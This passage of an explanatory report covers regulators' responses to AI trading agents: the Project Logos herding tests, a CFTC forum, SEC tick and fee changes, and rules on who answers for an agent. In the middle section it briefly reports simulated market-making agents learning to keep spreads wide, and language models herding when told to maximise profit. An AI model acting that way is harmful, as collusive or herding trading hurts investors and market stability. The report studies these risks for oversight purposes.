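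The Bank of England has rejected criticism from members of parliament that it was taking a wait-and-see approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's plans to test agents for herding. The main effort is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know which conditions make the agents' decisions more alike, and they plan to test ways of changing that behaviour.

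This should help to settle whether AI trading agents will herd. In earlier experiments, language models herded less than people, but they could be led to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit, as trading agents usually would be. Project Logos is about which assets agents choose to hold, so unless it also varies how the simulated exchange matches orders, it won't show whether batch auctions or gradual trading would make a rush to sell less harmful.

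### What the CFTC said in October

The CFTC is at an earlier stage. It set up an innovation task force in March 2026 and held its first public forum on October 28. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes an agenda with one session on how very advanced AI might change derivatives markets and another on which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf. OneChronos, the private venue that runs frequent auctions, was among the participating companies.

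Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach that would also take account of the risks, and asked the industry how the agency should respond. Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns income from the cryptocurrency it holds. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he used it to ask how the rules apply to software that trades for its user, and who is accountable for what the software does. Regulators have mostly written separate rules for this kind of responsibility and for how exchanges match orders.

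### Rules on prices and matching

The main US changes to pricing predate the current concern about agents. In 2024, the SEC decided to halve the tick to half a cent for shares whose average spread is 1.5 cents or less, and to lower the cap on exchanges' fees for access to a quote from 0.3 cents a share to 0.1 cents. An appeals court upheld both changes in October 2025, and the SEC then postponed compliance until November 2026.

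The two changes could have opposite effects if market makers learn to keep spreads wide. Smaller ticks make undercutting cheaper. But exchanges pay rebates to market makers out of access fees, and in Han's simulation a rebate of 0.2 ticks was enough to break up wide quotes among the less patient agents, while 0.1 ticks did little. A 0.1-cent fee could fund a rebate of up to 0.2 ticks where the tick is half a cent, but only 0.1 ticks where it is still a cent. Han's market had only two market makers, so the results are not a forecast, but they are a reason to watch less competitive shares closely.

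The SEC has also been reconsidering the rule that protects the best displayed quote, and held a public discussion of it in September 2025. Abolishing the rule would give brokers more freedom to ignore a small new exchange, which would weaken the case that a better design can succeed without a mandate. In the European Union, by contrast, a 2024 reform provides for a single feed of prices from all trading venues, which should make a good quote on a new venue easier to find.

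In August 2025, Hong Kong's exchange cut tick sizes by 50% to 60% for shares priced between HK$10 and HK$50. It planned to halve them for most cheaper shares in mid-2026 if this first stage went well.

### Rules on who answers for an agent

Existing rules hold firms responsible for what their software does. Since 2010, the SEC has required brokers to check orders against risk limits before they reach an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the order. In 2023 the SEC proposed further rules for brokers and advisers whose AI might put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The CFTC's 2020 principles require exchanges to prevent and manage disruption from electronic trading, without prescribing how.

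EU rules are more specific. Firms must test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. The EU's AI Act adds little for trading, because its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and some insurance but not securities trading.

It is harder to say who should pay when a retail customer's agent does something that neither the customer nor the broker intended. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's committee thinks firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. That record would also help an exchange apply its limits to the owner of several agents.

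Hong Kong's securities regulator told firms in November 2024 to have a person check investment advice produced by a language model before it reaches a client. This can work for a research note, but an agent that places its own orders leaves no time for such a check. Breeden doubts that regulators can realistically rely on a human to approve everything agents do.
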